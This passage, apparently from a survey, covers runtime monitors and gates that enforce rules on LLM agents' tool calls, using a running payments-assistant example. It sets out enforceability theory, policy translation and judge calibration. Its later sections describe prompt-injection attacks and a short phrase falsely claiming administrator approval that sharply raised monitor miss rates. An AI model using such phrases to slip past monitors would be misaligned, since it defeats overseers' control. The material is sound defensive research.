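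Zheng and colleagues therefore keep a log of authorised actions outside the agent's control. Software can add to this log but never delete from it. Restoring the agent to any checkpoint leaves the log unchanged, and the session must then continue with the monitor's latest state.

A similar problem arises if the session forks after e4 and each branch gets its own copy of A's total. Each branch can then pay A another 50, bringing the real total to 550. The branches need a shared counter, and the software must check and update it in one indivisible step. In Zheng and colleagues' design, all branches under the same policy share one log, and each authorisation is a single transaction.

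After a restore, the assistant may also repeat a call it has no record of making. If it proposes send_money(A,250) again after returning to the checkpoint at e3, the call could be a repeated request for the payment already made at e4 or a request for a second payment. If it is a repeated request, the software should return the stored result without sending money, and the total stays at 450. A second payment would raise the total to 700, so the gate must block it. Since the two calls have the same text, the software needs a separate record of which action each call refers to.

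Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a school approves the purchase of one laptop. The agent saves a checkpoint before the approval, authorises payment to one supplier, and restores the checkpoint to compare another. The restored agent can reuse the school's approval, but the log still contains the first payment, so the agent is not allowed to pay the second supplier.

They also require that an operation leave a permitted way to reach every outcome the task still needs. Suppose a software release must remain possible by both a normal route, which requires approval and then deployment, and an emergency route, which requires deployment and then a report. Each route is possible alone, but no gate can keep both open. If the gate lets the agent deploy first, approval can no longer come before deployment, so the normal route is closed. If it blocks early deployment, the emergency route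 is closed. The software must therefore reject an operation that would combine the two routes.

To find such conflicts, their checker lists all permitted ways to finish the task. It then removes each one that passes through a point where an outcome that is required and still possible has no permitted way to finish. Each removal can create new conflicts, so the checker repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove. If no way to finish remains, it rejects the operation and returns a proof.

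Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact checker needs four kinds of information: the task's structure and required outcomes, the links between calls and actions, earlier authorisations and progress, and the rules that apply to calls made during the operation. If any is missing, two situations that require different answers can look identical.

In tests with 2 to 128 outcomes, the checker took at most about 53 milliseconds to accept an operation. But the number of possible orders can grow very quickly: six calls with no fixed order can occur in 720 different orders, and ten can occur in more than 3.6 million.

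The method also requires a finite list of the calls and outcomes that remain possible. The payments assistant has no such list, because its user can always ask for another payment. For R1, R2 and R3, a shared state that survives every restore is enough to prevent the violations described above. Enforcing R4 also requires the assistant's cooperation, because after returning to the checkpoint at e3 it has no record of the payment at e4. The monitor has to tell it that A is still owed a receipt.

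## Which rules can be enforced by blocking calls?

If a gate blocks the payment to B at e5, the session still obeys R1. R4 is harder to enforce because an agent breaks it by omitting a receipt, so there is no call to block.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and halt the program if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks of operating systems work in this way. Schneider derives three requirements for any rule that such a monitor can enforce:

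- The rule must judge each execution by itself. A ban on payments that reveal the user's balance fails this test, because it depends on what the assistant would have paid if the balance had been different.
- The monitor cannot rely on future steps. If the sequence so far breaks the rule, the monitor must prevent it even when later steps could repair it, because the program might stop first.
- The monitor must reject every forbidden execution after finitely many steps.

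Only safety properties meet all three requirements. In one of Schneider's examples, which closely resembles R4, a seller must provide a service after a customer pays for it. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing.

A gate usually refuses a single call and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, a monitor that may either halt the program or notify it of the problem can enforce no more rules than one that can only halt it.

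### Holding back and inserting actions

Many monitoring tools can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, model a monitor as a machine that reads the program's actions and outputs a sequence that may differ from them. An edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or halt the program. They judge such monitors by two requirements:

- Soundness: the output always obeys the rule.
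- Transparency: if the program's actions already obey the rule, the monitor preserves their meaning.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks every payment is sound for all four rules of the payments assistant.

Which rules an edit automaton can enforce depends on whether it may delay actions. An automaton that may delay them can enforce any rule on finite traces, provided that software can evaluate the rule and the empty trace obeys it. It holds actions back until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them all.

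If the automaton must instead pass on each action of a compliant trace before it reads the next one, it can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce R4, for example. The trace e1 to e2 lacks a receipt, so a sound monitor must change it. But the trace e1 to e3 obeys R4 and begins with the same two events, so a transparent monitor must pass them on unchanged.

Ligatti and colleagues recommend this stricter model for interactive programs, in which an action must return a value before the program can continue. Tool-calling agents usually work this way, because their next output depends on the result of their last call.

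### A theorem for calls that cannot be undone

Ray adapts the theory to agents whose calls carry data and have irreversible effects. The gate can allow a proposed call, block it or replace it with another. The decision depends on the proposed call and the calls already executed. A blocked call has no outside effect, so it does not count as part of the executed trace.

A good prefix is a finite sequence that can be extended into a trace that obeys the policy. By Ray's theorem, a gate can soundly and transparently enforce a non-empty policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the gate's type recognises the policy's good prefixes. Here, the automata are keyed-counter automata, which can store a total for each payee. The theorem assumes that the gate receives the correct truth value of every atom. It excludes the empty policy because no output could obey a policy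 that permits no traces.

The conditions are sufficient because a gate can enforce the rule by running alongside the agent an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. The gate blocks any call that would move the automaton into a bad state and allows all others.

- The gate is sound because the executed calls always form a good prefix. A trace that violates a safety property would contain a prefix that is not good. If the gate blocks every call from some point on, the shorter trace contains no violation either.
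- The gate is transparent because every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never blocks any of its calls.

The first step in proving the conditions necessary is to show that a gate cannot enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Ray's traces are infinite, so for any such policy, some infinite trace x violates it even though each finite prefix of x is good. For R4, x could be a payment followed by an endless series of mailbox searches. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, then at each step the executed calls and the proposed call form the beginning of some compliant trace. If the agent were following that trace, transparency would require the gate to allow the call. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it must also allow the call when the agent is following x. It therefore allows all of x and is not sound.

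The gate itself can serve as an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. The automaton reads a finite sequence of calls and rejects it at the first call that the gate blocks or replaces. If the gate allows every call, the automaton accepts the sequence. Transparency ensures that the gate allows every call in a good prefix. Any other sequence contains a first call that makes compliance impossible, and soundness ensures that the gate does not allow that call.

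Ray's written definition of soundness must be corrected for this proof to work, because it rules out only finite prefixes that no continuation can repair, and x has no such prefix. Under that definition, a gate that allowed every call would be sound for R4. The proof is valid if soundness means that the executed trace satisfies the policy, as Ligatti and colleagues define it.

Substitution does not let the gate enforce more policies, but it can make blocking less disruptive. At e6, for example, the gate could replace the payment of 100 to A with one of 50, which would bring A's total to exactly 500, though the user may not want a partial payment. Ray also proves that a gate that makes some decisions at random can still enforce only safety properties.

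### Why a buffer can enforce R4 and a gate cannot

Ray applies the theorem to the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This is R4 with "confirmation" in place of "receipt". On finite sessions, the proof needs only two cases:

- In one session, the assistant pays and then confirms. The session obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the payment.
- In the other session, the assistant pays and then stops. When the assistant proposes the payment, the gate has the same information as before, so it must again allow it. The session then ends without a confirmation, and the gate cannot take the payment back.

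Replacing the payment does not help, because a different action would alter the compliant session and an equivalent payment would leave the problem as it was.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment in a buffer. If the confirmation arrives, the automaton releases both actions in their original order. If the session ends first, it discards the payment. The output never contains an unconfirmed payment, and a compliant session keeps all its actions.

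Buffering becomes awkward when R4 applies to each payee separately. Suppose R4 is the only rule in force, and after e6 the assistant sends a receipt to A but none to B. The buffer still holds everything from e4 onwards because the sequence as a whole does not yet satisfy R4, so the payments to A have to wait for B's receipt. The operator could use a separate buffer for each payee, but this would change the order of the payments. Ligatti and colleagues' definition of transparency allows this only if the two orders have the same meaning.

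In a session that never ends, a single buffer might never release some payments, because the assistant could always owe a receipt to either A or B. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes the same problem with a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the previous one, every resource gets closed, but at least one is always open.

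By Ray's theorem, a gate can therefore enforce the safety properties R1, R2 and R3, but not the response obligation R4. Ray's automata can store the approvals, totals and revocations needed for R1, R2 and R3. On the example trace, the gate blocks e5 and e6, and the assistant can still pay A another 50. The receipt for e4 is still missing after the gate blocks these calls.

### Four ways to get the receipt sent

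Schneider points out that a monitor can also enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one. But every safety property stricter than R4 forbids all payments. If such a property allowed a trace with a payment, it would also have to allow the prefix ending with that payment, and that prefix violates R4. An operator who wants to allow payments must therefore accept a weaker guarantee or give the enforcement software more powers.

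The operator could require the assistant to send a receipt as its next action after each payment. With weak next, this is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking every other call until the assistant sends the receipt. The assistant can still stop after paying, so the gate doesn't guarantee R4, but at most one payment can lack a receipt at any time. However, the gate also blocks some sessions that R4 permits, such as two payments followed by two receipts. And if the receipt tool keeps failing, the assistant can't make any other calls for the rest of the session.

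Another method is to hold the payment until the receipt is ready. The monitor would have to tell the agent that the payment had succeeded while the money was still in the user's account. That works only if the agent does not need the real result. If the receipt must quote the bank's transaction number, the agent cannot write it before the payment, and the monitor would hold the payment forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the similar example of a monitor that cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. They add that some actions have different effects if delayed, as a foreign-currency payment might if the exchange rate changed.

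A simpler version adds a tool that drafts receipts and allows a payment only if a draft for that payee exists. The agent then receives the real result of each payment, and the new rule is a safety property because it requires the draft to come before the payment. But the rule guarantees only that a draft receipt exists, so ordinary software still has to send it.

That software can be the monitor itself. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can insert an action only if it has everything the action needs, such as secret keys. To send receipts, the monitor would need access to the receipt tool and enough information to write the text. If it sends a receipt immediately after each payment, the assistant may send a duplicate later. Duplicates are sometimes harmless. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a passenger must show a ticket on a San Francisco cable car, and the monitor can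 safely insert that action early because showing the ticket twice does no harm. If a second receipt would confuse the payee, the monitor can block the assistant's copy, or wait until the session ends and send only the receipts that are still missing.

The last option requires the monitor to keep running after the agent stops. Ligatti and colleagues describe programs that other software has modified to close all open resources at every exit. A monitor that can only halt the program can safely let it open a resource, because the modified code will close it later. Similarly, a gate can allow payments if reliable code sends the missing receipts at the end of every session.

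Finally, the operator might cancel a payment that never gets a receipt, if the bank offers a cancellation period and the monitor acts before it expires. Running a call in a sandbox first can also make its effects reversible, but a real transfer has to happen outside the sandbox. Cancellation does not satisfy R4 as written, because the trace still contains a payment without a receipt. The operator would have to change the rule to require either a receipt or a cancellation. Cancelled payments would also complicate the totals for R2, as refunds do.

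### Events that a gate can only observe

So far, every event in the proofs has been a call that the gate could refuse. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes controllable events, which a monitor can prevent, from events that it can only observe, such as clock ticks.

Basin and colleagues compare two rules that are safety properties in the ordinary sense, though a monitor can enforce only one of them by blocking actions. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can block the login. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request, unless the system stops in the meantime. The trace still obeys this rule after three clock ticks without a delivery, but the fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor can't block that tick.

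Basin and colleagues adjust the definition of a safety property to account for events that a monitor can observe but not block. Every violation must already be final at some prefix that does not end with such an event. A rule fails this test if an event the monitor cannot block can turn a compliant trace into a violating one. For rules given as finite automata, an algorithm can decide whether a monitor can enforce them and, if so, construct the monitor. Deciding whether a rule is enforceable is PSPACE-complete.

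For the payments assistant, the agent's calls are controllable, but not the user's approvals and revocations, tool results, the clock or the agent's decision to stop. The table applies the test to the four rules and to two of the receipt deadlines.

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can a gate block it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A payment to an unapproved payee | Yes |
| R2 | A payment that takes a total above 500 | Yes |
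| R3 | A payment after a revocation | Yes |
| R4 | The end of the session | No |
| Receipt as the agent's next action | Any other action by the agent | Yes |
| Receipt within ten minutes | A clock tick | No |

R3 can be enforced even though the gate cannot prevent or cause a revocation. It only has to block the payments that come afterwards.

Small changes in a rule's wording can determine whether a gate can enforce it. For example, a gate can enforce the two-event deadline for a receipt if only the agent's actions count toward the deadline, but not if the user's approvals count too.

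Tool results can cause a similar problem for R2. Suppose A's total is 450 and the assistant sends 50 in a foreign currency. If the bank's result then shows that A received 52, the result is the event that breaks the limit. A gate can limit the amounts that the assistant requests, but to limit the amounts that payees receive, it would need a fixed exchange rate or a safety margin.

### A revocation while a payment is in flight

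Suppose that after e4 the assistant proposes to send another 50 to A, which R1 and R2 allow. The gate finds no revocation and releases the call. While the bank is processing the payment, the user revokes access. A second later, the bank reports that the payment succeeded.

Whether this breaks R3 depends on which moment the trace records as the payment. If the trace records it when the gate releases the call, the payment comes before the revocation and R3 holds. If the trace records it when the bank completes the transfer, the payment comes after the revocation and R3 is violated. No transparent gate can enforce this second version of R3, because the bank, not the agent, completes the violation. Since the user could revoke access at any time, a sound gate would have to block every payment.

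The operator should therefore define R3 in terms of released calls and tell users that a revocation stops new payments but not those already in progress. If the bank allows cancellation, the software can also try to cancel those payments, though it may be too late.

Even for this version of R3, the software must make the check and the release one indivisible step, as with the shared counter for forked sessions, so that no revocation can arrive between them.

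Holding payments in a buffer creates a longer gap. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* points out that uncontrollable events take effect at once, so they can overtake controllable events that the monitor has delayed. It replaces transparency with compliance, which requires the monitor to preserve the order of controllable events and pass on uncontrollable events as soon as they arrive.

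Suppose the assistant proposes a payment, the user revokes access, and the assistant then proposes the receipt. In that order, the session obeys both R3 and R4. But a buffer that waited for the receipt would release the payment after the revocation, which R3 forbids. The buffer must therefore check R3 again before releasing the payment, and here it would discard a payment that a gate without a buffer would have allowed.

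### Enforcers that cause actions

In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić study which MFOTL rules an enforcer can impose when it can cause some actions and suppress others. The operator has to list the actions of each kind. For the payments assistant, the enforcer could suppress payments and cause receipts. It should not be able to cause approvals, since it could then satisfy R1 by approving every payee itself.

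An enforcer that acts only in response to events has trouble with deadlines. Take the rule that a receipt must follow each payment within ten minutes:

G ∀p (send(p) → F[0,10min] receipt(p))

If the assistant did nothing after paying A, the enforcer would miss the deadline, as a monitor without a timer would. The enforcer could send the receipt as soon as the assistant paid, but then the assistant would have no chance to send its own.

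*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues) presents an algorithm for proactive enforcement, in which the enforcer can act even when the system does nothing. The enforcer responds to the system's events with reactive commands, which can suppress or cause events, and to clock ticks with proactive commands, which can only cause them. Such an enforcer could wait for most of the ten minutes and send the receipt only if the assistant had not done so. Although it still cannot stop the clock, the ten-minute rule becomes enforceable because it can make sure that the receipt is sent in time.

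*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presents their later tool, EnfGuard. It supports a larger part of MFOTL, adding functions, named subformulas and aggregations such as sums, which a rule like R2 needs. They tested EnfGuard on six benchmarks with real and synthetic rules and logs, and report that it is fast enough for real-time systems.

Causing an action also carries a risk that blocking does not. A receipt that the enforcer sends by mistake reaches a real person, whereas a blocked payment leaves the money where it was. The guarantee depends on the action succeeding, too. If the receipt service is down at the deadline, the payee receives nothing even if the enforcer issues its command on time.

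## Who writes the rules, and who decides whether a basic statement is true?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the formula expresses what the operator meant and that the monitor receives the correct truth value for each atom. But operators usually start from a policy in ordinary language, which somebody has to turn into formulas and then into tests that a program can run on a tool call.

### From a sentence to a running monitor

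ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, divides this work between a language model, ordinary code and a human reviewer. For R1, "No money goes to a payee whom the user has not approved", the steps might go as follows:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a formula with placeholders for the atoms, such as (¬[payment]) W [approval].
2. Ordinary code replaces each placeholder with a test from a fixed list. Some tests check whether the agent calls a given tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Others compare a count or an amount with a limit. Here [payment] becomes "the agent calls send_money".
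3. The software translates the finished formula back into ordinary language, and a person compares it with the original sentence.
4. During a session, code runs the tests on each proposed call, and the monitor uses the results to update its verdict.

The third step can catch a serious mistake. This formula means "no payment happens before an approval". A careful reviewer would notice that it leaves out the payee, the same omission that let the payment to B at e5 pass. The review works only if the back-translation is literal, because a looser one, such as "payees need approval before payment", would hide the mistake.

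In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a rule requires an approval, forbids refunds before the approval and limits a refund to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after the approval, the test "amount ≤ 42" is false, and the monitor rejects the call before it runs. Unlike R1, this rule requires an approval even in sessions without a refund, so an operator who meant only "no refund without approval" would need to write the rule with weak "until".

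Some tests need facts that the trace doesn't contain. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a gate whose rules can query a tool's database through functions that the tool's developer supplies. One shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule looks up the order to check the original payment method, but for a gift card it checks only whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this translation of the policy faithful, but the test does not establish that the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund could therefore go to a stranger's card unless the refund tool itself checks who owns it.

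### How well do language models translate policies?

According to the survey by Dantas and colleagues, language models write syntactically valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning. For example, R4, "A receipt to the payee follows every payment", could become G(send → F receipt) or G(send → X receipt), both of which are valid. They can only be told apart by a test such as two payments followed by two receipts, which satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

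The main difficulty is combining the atoms. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested models on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The models identified the atoms well but struggled with nested temporal and logical relations, especially when the text only implied a time condition. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for compact models. Without help, one of them wrote syntactically valid formulas for 95.7% of requirements but correct ones for only 68.5%. Restricting the output to the logic's grammar and supplying similar examples improved results the most. No method produced a correct formula for a requirement containing the garbled text "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

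An operator can make the task easier by first rewriting the policy as short, regular sentences. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models translate structured text more reliably, and that their explanations of the formulas help human reviewers. It leaves open whether supplying the correct atoms in advance would help. An agent's developer could easily do this because the tool list is known. However, the aerospace results suggest that it would fix only the easier part of the problem.

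Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a shop's whole written policy into Agent-C rules for its customer-service agent. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then handled simulated customers under these rules. It obeyed the policy in 100% of the tasks and completed 42.11% of them. Handwritten rules gave the same two figures, although the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks.

This is encouraging, but the 100% is weak evidence that the policy was translated correctly. A working gate blocks every violation of the rules it enforces, so the figure is informative only if the scoring used an independent reading of the policy. The equal completion rates show that the unnecessary checks caused no overall loss on these tasks. But Kamath and colleagues tested the generated rules only with ordinary customers, and a missing rule would matter most with customers who try to get around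 the policy.

Dantas and colleagues describe two ways to reduce translation errors: asking the user about ambiguous phrases and splitting a requirement into smaller parts. Neither guarantees the right meaning, and proving a translation correct remains an open problem.

### Checking the rules against each other

Software can find some mistakes without knowing what the operator meant. Suppose an operator combines three rules:

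- Every session includes a payment: F send.
- A receipt follows every payment: G(send → F receipt).
- The assistant sends no receipts: G ¬receipt.

No session can satisfy all three rules, but if the operator removes any one of them, a session can satisfy the other two. Such a set is called a minimal unsatisfiable core. It narrows down which rules the operator has to check. If the full set also contained R1 and R3, for example, neither would appear in this core.

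Xiao and colleagues' software lists every such core, since repairing one contradiction may leave others. It treats comparisons as plain atoms, so it also has to add facts about numbers, such as that a count of at most 5 cannot exceed 7. Each rule can also include an assumption about the agent's surroundings. If these assumptions exclude each other, as when one rule covers only business accounts and another only private ones, the rules never apply together and the software reports no conflict. Agent-C can detect a contradiction with one query before a session starts. Kamath and colleagues prove that if no continuation of the empty trace satisfies the rules, no trace does.

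Dropping the first of the three rules removes the contradiction but leaves an odd policy that permits only sessions without payments. The receipt rule holds vacuously in those sessions because there is no payment for it to apply to.

A rule can also hold vacuously because of a faulty atom. If a developer renames send_money to transfer_funds and nobody updates the atom "send", then R1, R2 and R3 hold in every session, whatever payments the assistant makes. Ray analyses a check for whether a rule can ever reject anything, but it would miss this error if it still listed send_money as a possible call. Operators can catch the error by counting how often each rule's trigger occurs in recorded sessions. For example, Kekatos and colleagues had a rule about switching off protections that never fired on AgentDojo, because the benchmark has no tools for switching them off.

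Proofs can cover the enforcement software itself. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the call checker in Lean, a language whose compiler also verifies mathematical proofs. The guarantee still depends on the Python code that translates policies, on developers' labels for data sources, and on tools doing only what their descriptions state.

It also depends on the policy being complete. In one example, an agent should send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The original rules allowed one message with public content to Alice's address, so the agent could have sent her unrelated public text. A further rule required the text to come from the tool that removes private fields. An attacker's document could still pass through that tool, so the policy needed another rule about the tool's input. The final policy stopped this and still allowed all six legitimate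 orders of the steps. The monitor applied each version correctly, so the gaps came from missing rules.

Missing rules can matter more than atoms with wrong values. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, and their rules caught 75.1%. When they gave the monitor the correct value of its most influential atom, which records whether the requested action succeeded, the rate rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining failures to gaps in the rules. The atoms in this test, such as "the agent called this tool", come directly from the trace, so there is little room for error in their values.

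### Sorting tools into classes

Atoms are less reliable when rules have to cover many applications. Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules about five classes of action: destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring something. They assigned tools to classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names.

To measure accuracy, they labelled 54 tools by hand. The keywords produced 27 correct class labels and 3 wrong ones, and missed 5. Precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, was 27/30 = 0.90. Recall, the share of correct labels that the keywords found, was 27/32 = 0.84. The keywords were weakest at recognising tools that send data out, finding four of six.

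They then kept the rules fixed and compared four ways of assigning classes. The table shows how often at least one rule fired. STAC is a collection of recorded attacks that chain ordinary-looking calls.

| Method of assigning classes | Successful AgentDojo attacks | Harmless AgentDojo runs | STAC attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keywords, corrected by the hand labels | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
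| Keywords, plus any class they missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring tools that match several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

The hand labels are the most accurate, but they raise the false alarm rate on harmless runs from 29.3% to 43.9%. Better labels help the monitor recognise a payment but don't indicate whether the payment is legitimate.

An early version counted any tool whose name contained "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. The tool invite_user_to_slack contains these letters, so each invitation counted as an approval and stopped the rules from flagging violations for the rest of the run. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed this error and a similar one, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

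The two kinds of atom in R1 therefore need different care. A monitor that wrongly classifies a call as a payment may block that one call, but one that wrongly records an approval may allow every later payment that depends on it. For a single application, the safest method is a handwritten list of the tools that count as approvals.

### Atoms about meaning

The operator might also forbid receipts that contain personal data about anyone except the payee. A pattern can find a card number but not a sentence that reveals somebody's illness, so a judge, usually a language model, must decide whether the atom "contains personal data" is true. The judge will sometimes be wrong.

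The judge gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls whose score reaches a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of violating calls that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted calls that it blocks. Take an invented judge with three possible scores:

| Score | Violating receipts | Permitted receipts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
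| Low | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

If the gate blocks only high scores, it misses 40% of violations and blocks 5% of permitted receipts. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses only 10% of violations but blocks 30% of permitted receipts. If it blocks high scores and a random half of medium scores, it misses 25% of violations and blocks 17.5% of permitted receipts.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that, for any permitted miss rate, the gate makes the fewest false blocks by blocking scores in order of their likelihood ratio, starting with the highest. No method does better with the same information, so the operator can only choose among the best achievable pairs of miss and false-block rates.

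Knowing where an instruction came from can help a judge tell authorised calls from unauthorised ones. Ray made 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo. Both cases in a pair had the same call and text, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. The judge had to rate the unauthorised case as riskier. A judge that sees only the call has to guess, which gives a score of 0.5. When told the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, but one with 3 billion scored only 0.561, so the extra information helps only if the judge can use it.

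Adding a second judge has a less certain effect. If each judge misses 10% of violations and the gate blocks a call whenever either reports a violation, the combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, depending on how many violations both miss. The combined false-block rate can be as high as the sum of the two judges' rates.

### Errors over a long session

A low miss rate per call can still be too high for a session. If a judge misses each violation independently with probability 1% and the agent attempts 100 violating calls, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each of the 100 calls instead has a 10% chance of being a violation, that probability falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

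Independence is a strong assumption. If the agent repeats the same misleading message 100 times, the judge may miss either every copy or none, and the risk for the session stays at 1%. In the worst case, each miss happens in a different session, and the risk reaches 100%. Dividing the permitted risk by the number of steps gives a limit per step that works in all these cases. To keep the risk for 100 steps below 5%, the judge may miss at most 0.05% of violations.

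### A guarantee that may block everything

Ray sets the threshold with conformal calibration, a method that needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The operator collects n known violations and has the judge score them. For a permitted miss rate τ, the operator multiplies n + 1 by τ, rounds down to a whole number k, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

With 35 violations and a permitted rate of 10%, the product is 36 × 10% = 3.6, so the threshold is the third-lowest score. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 36 places when ranked with the other 35, so the probability that it falls below the threshold and gets through is at most 3/36, or 8.3%.

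This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that the new violation comes from the same population as the collected ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible collections, so an unlucky collection can give a worse threshold.

If the operator has too few examples, k is zero and the gate meets the guarantee only by blocking every call. With 17 violations and a permitted rate of 5%, the product is only 0.9. The operator needs at least 19 violations for k to be above zero. Over 100 steps, each step may miss only 0.05%, so the operator needs 1,999. Calibrating on complete sessions brings the minimum back to 19, but then the recorded sessions as a whole must resemble future ones.

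Ray's experiment with 23 judges ran into this limit. The judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left too few violations for a 5% target, so all 23 thresholds blocked everything. At a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the users' tasks. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of the attackers' goals, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so it may not meet even that target.

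The probability that a judge scored a random attacker's goal higher than a random user's task ranged from 0.660 to 0.858 across the judges. Larger models were not consistently better at separating the two groups. These results may understate what a judge could do with the full trace, because the judges received only the instruction and some of the attackers' goals look harmless out of context.

### When an attacker can write to the judge

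Calibration fails if an attacker can change the text the judge reads, because new violations then no longer resemble the collected ones. Ray measures this danger by a margin η, the most an attacker can raise the miss rate by adding a limited amount of text. A gate calibrated to a session risk of δ then has a risk of up to δ + Hη over H steps.

If an attacker can raise the miss rate at each step by up to η, the operator can compensate by calibrating each step to δ/H − η instead of δ/H. This works only if η is smaller than δ/H. For a 5% risk (δ) over 100 steps (H), η must be below 0.05 percentage points.

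The measured effects were far larger. Ray added one phrase to the attackers' goals, a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. Ray tried only one phrase in this test, so a determined attacker might do better.

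Such a phrase has no effect on R2 or R3, because their monitors check amounts and revocations instead of judging text. An operator should therefore use a judge only for the atoms that need one. A rule about receipts with personal data could use exact tests for the recipient and a judge only for the receipt's wording.

### What blocking does to the error rates

Developers often measure a judge on recorded sessions in which nothing was blocked. These measurements may not hold once the gate is running, because the recordings don't include an agent's reactions to being blocked. After the gate stops the payment to B at e5, for example, the assistant might give up, ask the user for approval, or try to move the money another way.

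Ray proves that such recordings are not enough to determine how well a gate will work. In one example, two agents each make two calls, and a judge gives every call the same score. Each agent's first call has a 20% chance of being a violation. If the gate allows the first call, both agents always make a permitted second call, so their recordings without a gate look identical.

Suppose that no violation may get through. Since the scores carry no information, the gate must block every first call, and 80% of these blocks are mistakes. After a block, the first agent always proposes a permitted call, so the gate can allow its second call. The second agent proposes a violation half the time, so the gate must block its second call too. The expected number of wrongly blocked calls is 0.8 for the first agent and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for the second. No analysis of the original recordings could reveal this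 difference.

Experiments with a real agent support the same conclusion. Ray ran 389 attack scenarios from AgentDojo with and without a gate. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes steered the agent into a different attack. Results also varied slightly between repeated runs, so chance may explain some of these cases.

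A gate can use the agent's reaction to a block as evidence. In a small mathematical model, Ray let a blocked agent try again and made the risk of the second call depend on the score of the first. With session risk limited to 5%, the best gate with a full memory wrongly blocked an average of 0.551 calls per session, compared with 1.137 for the best gate with a single fixed threshold. To use this in practice, the operator must run the agent with the gate switched on to learn how the agent reacts to blocks.

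## How do working systems gate tool calls, and what happens to the agent?

The outcome of a session depends on how the agent reacts when the gate refuses a tool call, so tests of working gates measure both how often the agent breaks a rule and how often it still finishes its work.

### From a proposed call to a refusal

Most gates follow the same cycle. When the payments assistant proposes send_money(B,40) at e5, the steps are:

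1. The software intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It grounds the atoms of each rule. The call sends money to B, and the only approval on record is for A.
3. It tries the call out by adding it to the monitored trace. R1 becomes permanently violated.
4. It rolls the monitor back to its state after e4 and sends the model an explanation in place of a tool result.

If the call had broken no rule, the software would have kept the monitor's new state, run the tool and added the result to the event.

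A permanent violation lasts for the rest of the session, so without the rollback, e5 would leave R1 marked as violated even though B had received nothing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) makes a similar correction to a benchmark that scores sessions by replaying their calls on a fresh database. It deletes the refused calls before the replay, which has no gate and might carry them out.

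The check itself can also fail. In Reddy and colleagues' software, a gate that crashes lets the call through, so a programming error never blocks legitimate work. Kamath and colleagues' gate, Agent-C, runs a call only if a solver confirms that the rules permit it, so a call does not run if its check exceeds the two-minute limit. Agent-C's approach is safer for payments, because a bug in a gate that lets calls through when it crashes could leave R1 unenforced until somebody read the error log.

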